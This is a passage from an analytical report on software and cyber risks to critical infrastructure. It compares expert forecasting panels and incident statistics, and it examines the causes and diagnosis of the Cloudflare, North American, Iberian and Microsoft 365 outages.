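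There is also an inconsistency about prompting. In the main text, the researchers write that they avoided suggesting trends from their earlier work and used only open questions. Their appendix, however, lists five such trends for interviewers to raise:

- More services are becoming critical infrastructure, such as online shopping and cloud computing.
- AI will make truth hard to distinguish from fiction.
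- People will be unable to distinguish accidents from malicious activity in complex systems.
- Complexity will cause more accidents and catastrophic failures.
- AI-driven attacks will lead to an arms race between malware and defences against it.

According to a note, interviewers should probably raise only the first two of the five prompts. The prompting weakens some findings more than others. The panel's view that parts of the internet have become critical infrastructure closely resembles the first prompt, so it is hard to treat as spontaneous. The prompt about complexity may have raised the ranking of cascading problems. But two of the prompts concerned AI and none mentioned poor response, so prompting should have favoured AI over poor response. The panel ranked them the other way round, which if anything makes AI's low place more credible. The confusion of accidents with attacks did not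 emerge as one of the nine risks even though interviewers had the futurists' forecast of it, but many of them may never have read that forecast out.

The ordinary questions could also have influenced the experts' answers. One asked which "combinations of incidents and errors" could do serious damage in the expert's sector, and another asked for a possible series of incidents. Experts answering these questions will naturally describe errors and chain reactions.

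### Panels that answered other questions

Other groups have asked experts about related subjects. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study on the harms AI might cause by 2030. Joinson, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Trends and Horizon-Scanning Report 1*, asked which new technologies matter most for cybersecurity, on behalf of CRANE, a UK research network. Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti, at the University of Agder in Norway, presented three stories of future attacks to AI researchers in *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks*. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) brought together senior practitioners for *When digital systems fail*, which concentrates on unintended disruption.

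| Exercise | Who took part | What they judged | Could they choose poor response? | What came out high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weir and colleagues, infrastructure panel | 22 experts, mostly in the UK | Software risks to infrastructure by 2040 | Yes | Poor response, attacks via humans |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts from many countries | 24 risks from AI by 2030 | No | Dangerous capabilities, competition, weapons and cyberattacks |
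| Joinson and colleagues | 44 people, then 26, mostly UK academics in the first round | Technologies that affect cybersecurity | No | AI agents and other AI technologies |
| Helgeland and colleagues | 4 AI researchers | Three AI attack scenarios | No | Rented AI ransomware |
| UNDRR | Senior practitioners from public bodies, universities and companies | Large accidental digital failures | They set priorities together | Chain reactions, fallback and recovery |

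The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave the AI risk "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Participants also put this risk among their top three concerns more often than any other.

The two rankings can both be right, because the AI experts compared risks from AI with each other, while the infrastructure experts compared those risks with everything else that might go wrong. Someone could consistently believe that cyberattacks are among the worst risks from AI and that a utility should still spend any extra money on drills first. The category is also too broad to settle much about infrastructure, since it includes biological and nuclear weapons as well as malware.

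The two groups disagree more genuinely about how much precautions will help. The infrastructure experts seemed to think that research and regulation would deal with most AI threats. The AI experts thought that practical, cost-effective measures would lower the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks from 21 to 12 per cent, a reduction of less than half. The questions were not identical, and Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so respondents may have imagined different ones. Still, the AI experts appear noticeably less confident that others will solve the problem.

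Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise belief and that small changes to the definition of a catastrophe could shift them, so the figures should not be read as measured frequencies. They also note that forecasting tournaments gave chances of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, though for a far worse event with 800 million deaths.

The option closest to a human factors problem was "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes operators trusting a machine too much. It ranked twentieth out of 24 for severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest this may be because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could name any risk as a concern, or because the severity scale missed something they cared about. It seems plausible that many experts expect overreliance to cause frequent, moderate harm, which would worry them but not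 score highly on a scale that ends at a million deaths. Experts rated vulnerability to overreliance as high in health care, where a wrong diagnosis can hurt someone the same day.

The surveys in Joinson and colleagues' CRANE exercise asked only about technologies, so they could not have found that people were the main problem. The first asked participants to rank 63 technologies, in groups, by their likely impact on cybersecurity. The second asked how much research 32 of these needed and how easily adversaries could exploit them. AI agents, AI-written software and AI medical diagnosis regularly scored high on both. Human problems came up in workshops, where people could talk freely. The research gaps that emerged included security for human-centred systems, human oversight, and liability for damage caused by AI.

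Joinson and colleagues then had the AI model Claude play two reviewers and score how relevant each research gap was to each theme. The reviewers' agreement was 0.953, where 1 is complete agreement. This shows that Claude answered consistently, but not whether another person would have given the same scores. A human researcher checked the results.

In the Agder study, four experts judged the likelihood of three scenarios: ransomware with AI tools that an unskilled criminal could rent, a state combining AI with quantum computers to break encryption, and AI running whole attack campaigns by itself. All four thought the ransomware highly likely, largely because criminals already use most of the techniques involved. They disagreed about the quantum attack, and three of them gave the autonomous campaigns a medium likelihood. Helgeland and colleagues assumed in every scenario that attackers would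 get in mainly through phishing, so the study cannot support the claim that future attackers will mostly enter by deceiving people.

The panel also had only four members, one of whom, an AI hardware specialist, reported only general knowledge of cybersecurity. Helgeland and colleagues describe a "lens effect", in which an expert who studies social media, for instance, may give more weight to publicly visible dangers than to stealthy technical ones. They consider this a source of diversity rather than an error. That is reasonable in a large and varied group, but replacing one person on a panel of four could change the result. The participants' reasons are more useful than their ratings. They pointed out that the most powerful AI models are also the hardest to explain, which makes it difficult to identify failures or decide who is accountable.

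The views of UNDRR's experts come closest to those of the infrastructure panel. They consider a "digital pandemic", a large and escalating failure of critical digital systems, plausible and warn that existing frameworks could not manage one. They want governments to map how sectors depend on each other, plan jointly for such failures and keep non-digital ways of running essential services. They also emphasize coping with a failure whatever its cause.

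Ranking human weaknesses and AI threats on one list allows a fairer comparison between them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did roughly this in its forecast of threats for 2030. *Skills shortage and unpatched systems soar to high-ranking 2030 cyber threats* reports that organisational weaknesses rose in the experts' ranking, as did "Abuse of AI".

### From poor response to "cyber continuity"

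The infrastructure panel based its remedies on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. One participant called cybersecurity "an impossible objective" with the new technologies, and another wanted people to accept that bad things will happen and prepare to respond quickly. For the panel, resilience included planning for incidents, spare capacity, systems that fail gradually, and red teaming, in which specialists simulate an attack on a whole organisation, including its staff. Participants wanted regulation to push companies towards this, since a private owner does not bear the full cost of a blackout. Some also wanted the law to change, because providers of software services do not face the kind of liability that manufacturers face for faulty products.

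According to Lancaster University's *Interlinked Futures Project*, the result led the researchers to a new problem they call cyber continuity, "the human aspects of surviving attacks and learning from them". The follow-up, Lancaster's *Cyber Continuity Project*, run jointly with University College London, is looking for small changes that software development teams can make to reduce the damage from a disaster and speed up recovery. Its examples are restoring backups regularly, building a "red button" that shuts a system down before the damage spreads, and running several different implementations of the same function.

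Each of these measures reduces a different part of the harm. A water company that regularly practises restoring its controllers from backups should need fewer hours to do it after an attack. A red button can interrupt a cascade, and different implementations are less likely to fail together from one flaw. None of these measures identifies the cause of a failure, although they may give engineers more time to look for it. Like the spare pump, they can restore service while an intruder still has a way in. They can also be expensive, since running two different control systems means maintaining both and training staff on each.

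In *The Last Line of Defense*, Weir and Ryan (2026) argue that software professionals can limit the damage from disasters at an appropriately low initial cost, and that EU law is starting to require them to. They propose four design principles and illustrate them with short case studies. The Lancaster project's first step is another Delphi study, with a one-hour interview and a half-hour follow-up. The study should turn up useful techniques, especially from people who have lived through a major failure. Testing whether those techniques work will require timing recoveries with and without them.

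## What incident counts and operator surveys show

The expert panels made forecasts, while security companies and governments keep records of past incidents. These records provide a rough check on how often attackers get in through people and how often organisations can find out what went wrong. The figures differ widely, mostly because their compilers count different things.

### How attackers get in

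The US telecoms company Verizon publishes one of the best-known collections of incident data. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, supplied by almost a hundred contributors such as security firms, insurers and police forces. More than 22,000 were breaches, meaning that someone unauthorised definitely obtained data. Among breaches not caused by staff errors or insider misuse, 31 per cent began with an exploited vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an attacker in. Another 16 per cent began with phishing, 13 per cent with stolen credentials such as passwords, and 6 per cent with pretexting, in which an attacker uses an invented story to talk the victim into helping, often by phone. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), vulnerabilities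 had never overtaken stolen credentials in the previous 18 editions.

Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google, bases *M-Trends 2026* (2026) on its own investigations. The report also lists exploited vulnerabilities first, at 32 per cent of the 2025 cases in which investigators identified how the attackers got in. Voice phishing came second at 11 per cent, and stolen credentials accounted for 9 per cent. Email phishing fell to 6 per cent, from 22 per cent in 2022.

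ENISA's latest threat landscape gives almost the opposite picture. Phishing accounted for 60 per cent of observed intrusions and exploited vulnerabilities for 21 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*. But of the 4,875 incidents ENISA analysed, 77 per cent were denial-of-service attacks, according to CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe*. These attacks flood a service with traffic and don't require breaking into it. That leaves at most about 1,120 intrusions, so phishing started no more than about 14 per cent of all the incidents.

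| Collection | What the percentages are shares of | Phishing and similar deception | Stolen credentials | Exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | About 20,000 breaches, without errors and insider misuse | 22% | 13% | 31% |
| Mandiant | Investigations that identified the way in | 17% | 9% | 32% |
| ENISA | Observed intrusions | 60% | Not listed separately | 21% |

None of these is a random sample of attacks. Companies tend to hire Mandiant when an incident is serious. Verizon collected much more bulk data this year from large extortion campaigns. In one such campaign, attackers used a single flaw in Oracle's business software to break into more than 100 organisations. If each victim counts as a breach, that flaw alone adds more than 100 to the number of breaches attributed to vulnerabilities. Verizon acknowledges that common types of attack, such as ransomware, may be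 overrepresented because so many examples are available.

In other datasets, phishing was the most common way for attackers to get in. It ranked first among the cases that Cisco's response team handled in early 2026, according to Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026), and in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), a study of 600 breached organisations.

Incident counts also depend on how incidents are categorised. In Verizon's breach data, stolen credentials fell from 22 to 13 per cent of entry points in a year, but three points of that drop came from Verizon starting to count pretexting separately. Attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches, often after getting in another way, so a utility that looked only at entry points would underestimate how useful credentials are to attackers.

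The overall figures are an uncertain guide to the risk to infrastructure. Utilities had 597 breaches. Where the motive was known, 71 per cent of breaches at utilities involved espionage, while 89 per cent of those in transport involved money. Spies usually don't want to disrupt the water supply, so the number of data breaches is a poor measure of the danger to it.

### What counts as human

Verizon finds a "human element" in 62 per cent of breaches, a category that covers more than mistakes. DomainTools, a security company, reproduces its main parts from the 2025 edition of Verizon's report: credential abuse in 32 per cent of breaches, social actions such as phishing in 23 per cent, errors in 14 per cent and interaction with malware in 7 per cent. SANS Institute's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024) explains that the human-element figure fell slightly to 68 per cent that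 year because Verizon had stopped including malicious insiders.

The four parts add up to 76 per cent, more than the 2025 total of 60, because one breach can involve several of them. One could reasonably exclude credential abuse, since a criminal can take passwords from a leaked database without deceiving anyone. The human element would then fall to between 28 per cent (60 − 32) and 44 per cent (23 + 14 + 7). IBM uses a narrower category, human error, which accounts for 26 per cent of breaches. AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity* reports that IBM attributes the rest to malicious attacks (51 per cent) and IT failures (23 per cent). A breach that began with an employee falling for a phishing email would probably count towards Verizon's human element but IBM's malicious attacks.

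A broader definition that included failures to patch known flaws would push the figure above 62 per cent. The US cyber agency CISA lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and in 2025 organisations fully patched only 26 per cent of the listed flaws found on their systems. About 80 per cent of the flaws under near-constant attack had been public since before 2024. An attack through one of these is technical, but the organisation had a long time to install the patch. However, the typical organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix, up from 11 the year before, so the problem may be too much work rather than neglect. Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "human and systemic failures", but that category covers almost any cause.

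Verizon's treatment of errors shows how blaming carelessness can hide weaknesses in a process. In 88 per cent of errors in public administration, someone sent information to the wrong recipient. Verizon attributes 91 per cent of the sector's errors to carelessness and only 1 per cent to inadequate processes, the kind of labelling that Woods and Dekker criticise. Yet it recommends adding safeguards to large mailings, which would change the process.

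### Where the trail goes cold

The most useful measure of untraceable failures would be the share of incidents in which nobody ever found the entry point, but the headline figures omit it. Mandiant calculates its percentages only from cases with an identified entry point. If its investigators had found no entry point in 30 per cent of cases, the 32 per cent reported for exploited vulnerabilities would be about 22 per cent of all cases.

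Verizon treats "unknown" as "unmeasured" and leaves unknown values out of its sample sizes. Its four main routes of entry account for 66 per cent of about 20,000 breaches. But 20,000 is nearly every breach left after excluding errors and misuse, and contributors are unlikely to have found the route for almost all of them. The other third may therefore include breaches with no recorded route, as well as breaches that began in less common ways.

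For two of Mandiant's categories, which together make up 19 per cent of identified cases, the recorded entry point may be only the earliest step that investigators could see. The stolen credentials category typically includes cases in which the first sign of trouble is an intruder logging in with a valid password, and investigators may never learn how the intruder got it. The other category, "prior compromise" (10 per cent), covers cases in which one group of attackers used a foothold that another had established. A water company that reset a stolen password without learning how it leaked could have the new one stolen too.

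Many organisations also learn about an intrusion from someone else. In 2025, 52 per cent of Mandiant's clients found the evidence themselves, outsiders such as the police told 34 per cent, and the attackers told the remaining 14 per cent, usually with a ransom note. The median intrusion lasted 14 days before anyone noticed it, and 122 days in espionage cases. These medians exclude intrusions that nobody has found yet.

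### Whether AI has changed the counts

Most of these incidents predate the strongest current AI models, as Verizon notes about its own data. Mandiant saw attackers using AI more but did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

Verizon also used data on attackers from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic took action against 793 malicious actors who had used its models for cyberattacks. Of the techniques for gaining access that they sought help with, 44 per cent involved phishing and 32 per cent involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Yet phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16 per cent. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, although AI-assisted phishing may work better against individuals, whom the dataset excludes.

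This is weak evidence, because a share can stay constant while the total grows. If AI helped attackers double both phishing breaches and other breaches, phishing would still account for 16 per cent. The categories also don't record whether attackers used AI, so a phishing email written by AI counts the same as one written by a person. Measuring AI's effect requires experiments that compare the two.

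### Outages without an attacker

Collections of breaches contain almost no information about the ordinary failures that cause most service outages. European telecoms companies must report major outages whatever the cause, and national authorities send summaries to ENISA. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) analyses 188 such incidents and measures harm in user hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the hours they were affected.

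| Cause | Incidents | User hours lost (millions) | Millions per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 (60%) | 548 | 4.8 |
| Human error | 35 (19%) | 402 | 11.5 |
| Natural phenomena | 25 (13%) | 605 | 24.2 |
| Malicious action | 15 (8%) | 184 | 12.3 |

Human error caused fewer than a fifth of the incidents, but on average, each did more than twice as much harm as a system failure. Attackers caused fewer still, and hardly any of the harm they did came from hacking. Of the 184 million user hours lost to malicious action, arson accounted for 93 million, cable cutting for 61 million and cable theft for 30 million.

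In *2024 Telecommunications Cyber Threat Overview*, Boutemeur (2025) used public sources to count 30 cybersecurity incidents at telecoms organisations. The groups involved included spies such as Salt Typhoon. An intruder who quietly copies data causes no outage, so the incident is unlikely to appear in the outage reports.

The boundary between human error and system failure is also blurred. Faulty software changes and updates accounted for 341 million lost user hours under human error and 183 million under system failure. People wrote, tested or approved the changes in both groups. Counting all of them as human error would raise that category's total to 585 million and reduce system failures to 365 million, making human error the larger category.

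Third parties, such as suppliers and contractors, were responsible for 65 of the 188 incidents, or 35 per cent. These incidents overlap with the causes in the table, as 42 were system failures and 19 were human errors. Third-party involvement matters for diagnosis because the telecoms company may need the third party's logs, as the futurists in Weir and colleagues' earlier study predicted. It is unclear how fast the problem is growing, because Naydenov and colleagues give the 2023 figure as 52 in one place and 38 in another.

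The table lists a cause for each of the 188 incidents, which is some evidence that failures aren't becoming untraceable, at least in telecoms. But it is better evidence that companies can place a failure in a broad category than that they can find its root cause. "System failure" is broad enough to include a fault that nobody fully understands, and a company can know that a software bug caused an outage without knowing why the bug appeared that night.

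Harm varies far more from year to year than the number of incidents does. ENISA attributed 90 per cent of the user hours lost in 2021 to human error.

| Year | User hours lost (millions) | Human error | System failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,106 | 90% | 7% |
| 2023 | 3,906 | 5% | 88% |
| 2024 | 1,743 | 23% | 31% |

The change probably arises because a few enormous outages dominate each year's total, and whichever category they fall into comes out on top. Telecoms staff are very unlikely to have become so much more careful in two years. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that the drop in 2024 may reflect better outage management and more resilient networks. That may be partly true, but one year without a giant outage would produce the same drop.

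### Industrial incidents that begin as a mystery

Breach reports and telecoms outages reveal little about pumps and turbines. The American company Dragos investigates incidents in operational technology (OT), and its *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* divides the company's 2025 response cases by how they began. The largest group, 30 per cent, began as unexplained operational problems such as inconsistent readings or failed hardware. Another 23 per cent began with malware and 23 per cent with ransomware. Owners could not explain the operational problems at first because nobody had yet collected the data needed to find the root cause.

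This is the statistic closest to the example of the pump that stops at two in the morning, and it supports the worry about diagnosis much better than the breach reports do. But the 30 per cent describes how cases began, and some owners presumably found the cause later. Dragos also gives percentages without the number of cases. If it handled 30 cases, the largest group would contain nine.

The cases are also unusual because each owner chose to call Dragos. An owner whose technician finds a worn bearing within an hour has no reason to call, which makes unexplained failures look more common than they are among all breakdowns. The opposite happens if an intruder stops a pump and the owner wrongly blames a worn bearing, because that owner does not call either. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

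Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. In many cases that began when someone noticed that "something seemed wrong", the telemetry (logs, measurements and network records) that could have revealed an attacker was never collected. Dragos sells network monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in a low estimate. The estimate may still be right, but "meaningful" is open to interpretation, and it is hard to see what list of the world's OT networks anyone could sample from.

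Dragos sponsored a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Dragos' *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* says that 49 per cent of respondents' organisations have detection designed for OT, but only 10 per cent report full visibility of the supervisory systems that operators use to control a plant. How common monitoring appears therefore depends on how much of it is required.

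Dragos also reports, in an account of its casework, that 82 per cent of owners lack clear criteria for when an operational problem should trigger a cyber investigation, but this figure may describe only organisations that went through an exercise with Dragos. It appears directly after results from tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident. In those exercises, 88 per cent of organisations struggled with detection, 94 per cent with containment and 82 per cent with activating their response plan. The matching 82s suggest that the figure for missing criteria also came from the exercises, and it may even be the same result in different words. Organisations that took part might be better prepared than most because they practised, or they might have asked for help because they knew they were weak.

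In a presentation, Dragos (2026) repeats the 82 per cent without mentioning exercises. It also states that 56 per cent "have no OT visibility", a stronger claim than the company's own data support. In the casework account, 46 per cent of architecture reviews found substantial gaps in visibility. The 56 per cent is the share of network penetration tests that revealed a failure to spot attackers using ordinary administration tools, which is much less serious than having no visibility.

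The same presentation warns that companies are deploying AI in plants before they can observe what happens there. When something goes wrong, investigators must consider AI error as well as an attack, an equipment failure or an authorised change. This follows from the theory and seems right, but the presentation gives no count of incidents in which AI made diagnosis harder.

Classification can also distort counts of industrial incidents. Dragos tracked ransomware attacks on more than 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and argues that people wrongly class many of them as office IT incidents. The computers that engineers use to program controllers often run Windows. If ransomware locks one and production stops, analysts who classify incidents by operating system will record it as IT, even though classifying by consequences would make it an operational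 technology (OT) incident.

Most of the incidents Dragos handled caused outages of at least a week, and the longest recovery took about three weeks. Faster diagnosis would shorten these outages substantially only if diagnosis accounted for much of the downtime.

### What operators report about themselves

Surveys can reach organisations that never hired an investigator. *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report* (Christopher, 2025) is based on a survey of more than 330 security professionals in energy, water, manufacturing, transport and other industries. In the previous year, 21.5 per cent of their organisations had experienced a cybersecurity incident, and four in ten of those incidents disrupted operations.

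The respondents' organisations detected 49 per cent of incidents within 24 hours and contained 55 per cent within 48 hours. Recovery was much slower, with nearly one in five incidents taking more than a month to remediate. This supports the infrastructure panel's concern about response, but suggests that the main delay is in restoration rather than detection. Christopher attributes the delay largely to the physical equipment. Before restarting a plant, operators must check the state of each device and make sure that the process is safe, so some of the delay is necessary and does not indicate a poor response.

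These percentages are based on few incidents. If 330 people answered the question, 21.5 per cent is about 71 organisations. If each had one incident, the 49 per cent for fast detection has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even in a random sample, and "nearly one in five" means roughly 13 incidents.

Self-reporting is also limited because people can report only the incidents they noticed. A water company without monitoring may truthfully report no intrusions. If it installs monitoring and finds two, it will look less secure in next year's survey. Self-reported detection times, like Mandiant's, leave out intruders who were never found. Respondents may also be judging their own work, although only 14 per cent felt fully prepared for emerging threats.

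Christopher's most practical finding is that organisations reported 1.7 times higher readiness if their exercises included field technicians and operators. This fits the idea that people close to the equipment can make sense of odd failures. However, well-run organisations may be more likely both to include technicians and to feel ready, and organisations that feel ready may not recover faster. Dragos instead attributes the 1.7 figure to having an incident response plan, which is a different measure and easier to adopt.

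Regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly 50 per cent fewer financial losses and safety impacts. Christopher credits the discipline that regulation imposes, which is plausible because rules on logging and access control should help staff to limit an incident. But the comparison covers only around 71 affected organisations, which leaves a few dozen in each group. Size and money could also explain some of the difference, since Christopher notes that larger organisations with regulatory mandates are progressing faster than smaller ones.

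For a town with eight hours of water in its tank, the most valuable measure of readiness may be how long staff can run the pumps by hand, which neither detection time nor a feeling of preparedness captures. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, similarly argues that US policy on AI security should make keeping operations going a central aim. The group reached this view after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and security. Roundtable participants can identify what is worth measuring, but an owner would learn more by switching off the automatic controls during a planned exercise and timing how long the staff could cope.

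### Why quiet years prove little

All of these sources describe common incidents better than rare disasters. They also include few near misses, or failures that someone caught in time, although these might reveal the most about how a larger failure could start. Only one of the 188 telecoms reports for 2024 was about a near miss.

ENISA's telecoms records cover 1,930 incidents over 13 years. Suppose that in that time no shared software flaw has shut down most of Europe's mobile networks at once. If such a failure had a 20 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for 13 years would still be about 5 per cent (0.8^13). The records alone therefore cannot confidently rule out a yearly risk of nearly 20 per cent, though the true figure could easily be a thousand times smaller.

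Adding more small incidents would not narrow the range much. Records of a thousand cable cuts show how often diggers hit cables and how long repairs take, but little about whether a hundred companies that rely on the same AI model would fail together. If companies adopt such models quickly, data from the past 13 years will be even less useful for predicting failures, because companies did not rely on shared models then.

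## What investigations of major outages found

Incident counts show how common failures are, but usually not what took up the time during an outage. Learning that requires tracing individual outages from the first error to the last repair. Investigators have found no attacker behind any of the outages in this section, although people suspected an attack more than once.

### An oversized file at Cloudflare

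Cloudflare's network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. On 18 November 2025 the company had its worst outage since 2019, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. Every few minutes, a query on that database built a file listing the traits, or features, used by Cloudflare's bot detector, a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person. After the change, the query also returned duplicate entries, and the file grew to more than 200 features. The software that routes traffic had room for only 200, so it crashed when it read the file. Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size, but going from the usual 60 or so features to more than 200 would more than triple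 it.

Customers saw the first errors at 11:28. An automated test caught the problem three minutes later, and staff began investigating a minute after that. They then followed two false leads.

During the Cloudflare outage, some of the team mistakenly suspected an attack. Engineers were updating a database gradually, so a query produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on. As a result, the network failed, recovered and failed again, which is very unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside systems, happened to go down too, so it looked as though an attacker was targeting both. Attackers had also recently been flooding networks with unusually large volumes of traffic. As with the contractor's Russian login in the Illinois pump case, each clue was real but had an innocent explanation.

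The other false lead was a storage service called Workers KV, which was failing because the routing software had crashed. Its errors seemed to be causing the other failures, so from 11:32 to 13:05 the team tried to fix it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. This mistake may have delayed the recovery more than the suspicion of an attack did, though the two overlapped and Cloudflare does not say how much time was lost to each.

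At 13:05 engineers let the storage service and a login service bypass the current routing software, which reduced the harm before anyone knew the cause. By 13:37 the team was confident that the bot detector's file had caused the outage. They tested an older copy and saw the service recover. By 14:30 they had sent that copy to the whole network, and most traffic returned to normal. Restarting the remaining services took until 17:06.

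Diagnosis therefore took a little over two of the three hours before most traffic returned. Halving it would have restored most traffic about an hour sooner, cutting the wait by a third. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as users' input, and to add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network. These switches resemble the "red button" in Lancaster's cyber continuity project. They could also speed up diagnosis, because engineers can turn off a suspect feature and see whether the errors stop.

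The outage also shows how hard it would be to count AI incidents. The faulty file was an input to an AI model, but the model made no mistake. Any program with a fixed limit could have crashed in the same way.

### Two blackouts

The 2003 North American blackout is an older example of slow diagnosis. On 14 August, shortly after two in the afternoon, alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off. The operators did not know that their alarms had stopped working, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was running normally. The company's computer staff knew that a server had failed but did not tell them. The operators had time to cut off some customers around Cleveland and Akron, but did not know that they needed to. Soon after four o'clock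 the failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated thought that cutting off those customers might have prevented the spread.

Operators in Spain and Portugal had almost no time to respond. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes a total blackout of the mainland of both countries at 12:33 local time, the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years. The problem was excessive voltage. Generators and other equipment can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. If the voltage rises too far, protective devices disconnect generators, which then stop absorbing reactive power. The voltage then rises further, and more generators are disconnected.

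The slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) give the sequence to the second:

- **12:32:57.** Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada.
- **12:33:16.** Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz.
- **12:33:17.** A further 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces.
- **12:33:19.** The peninsula's grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe's.
- **12:33:21.** The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

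These 24 seconds followed two hours of smaller disturbances. Voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30. Power had also been swinging back and forth across the network, and the French and Spanish operators calmed the swings with an agreed procedure. This raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. Low voltage during the swings had also forced staff to disconnect some shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and because staff switch the reactors by hand, nobody could connect the rest in time.

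Automatic defences then cut off customers, the usual remedy when a grid loses generators, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Thapa and colleagues worry that AI meant to dampen a disturbance might amplify it instead. In Spain, ordinary protective devices amplified the disturbance without any AI.

The blackout fits Perrow's theory better than Three Mile Island does, because the causes interacted in an unforeseen way and there was no time to work out what was happening. ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause, but it did find weaknesses that could have been fixed beforehand. Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the system's needs. Some conventional power stations did less to control voltage than the rules required, and faced no financial penalty for it. Spain also allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared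 with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected. The panel considers its remedies technically feasible already, so the blackout was not inevitable.

The case also suggests that better training can't fix every human-factors problem. Staff switched the reactors too slowly, but no amount of practice would have let them react within 24 seconds. Automatic switching would probably have helped more than training.

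### Eleven months to explain one minute

Power returned within 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. ENTSO-E took almost eleven months to explain the blackout. It set up its panel two weeks after the event, published a factual account on 3 October 2025, and published the root causes on 20 March 2026.

Much of the work was collecting data from different owners. ENTSO-E (2025) lists generating units, large grid users, and the operators of both long-distance and local networks as sources. The panel's published letters include ones asking the Spanish energy ministry and Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, for data. For the smallest solar installations, such as those on houses, the panel had to estimate how much generation had disconnected. It used reports from a single maker of inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid.

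This supports the futurists who told Weir and colleagues that causes would become harder to find when many organisations own parts of a system. But the panel did establish the causes, which limits their claim. European law required an investigation, and experts from unaffected grid operators in Austria and Hungary led it. The analysis alone need not have taken the full eleven months, because the panel had 49 members from many countries, met 16 times and had to agree on recommendations as well as causes.

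The blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear plants, as The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) recounts. When the final report came out, ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). That is mostly fair, though the panel's diagram of causes includes wind and solar plants running in a mode that ignored changes in voltage. The remedy is to make such plants help control voltage rather than to build fewer of them.

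The Iberian case suggests that "diagnosis" covers two jobs. Operators needed to know which parts of the grid they could safely reconnect to restore power, while investigators had to find out why the voltage had risen uncontrollably so that they could prevent another blackout. The second job can take much longer than the outage, in this case several hundred times as long, without delaying the return of power. But the same combination of conditions could cause another blackout before the investigators finish.

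### Microsoft's dormant defect

Email and many other Microsoft 365 services were disrupted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultancy's summary of Microsoft's final report.

Microsoft traced the outage to an update installed in July on the gateway servers that direct traffic to its services (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Under certain loads, tasks inside a server queued for the same resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mainly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the queues are less severe. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

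Microsoft (2026) says that in November, maintenance had reduced the number of available servers and traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the email gateways while North American use was at its peak. The gateways would normally have coped with this combination, but the July defect turned it into an outage. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive.

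Microsoft's explanation changed slightly in the following week. Its preliminary report of 15 November attributed the loss of nearly 14 per cent of server capacity to an unrelated issue the day before. The final report of 20 November gave the cause as planned maintenance. These could be two descriptions of the same event, but they could lead to different remedies, since rescheduling is an option only for planned maintenance.

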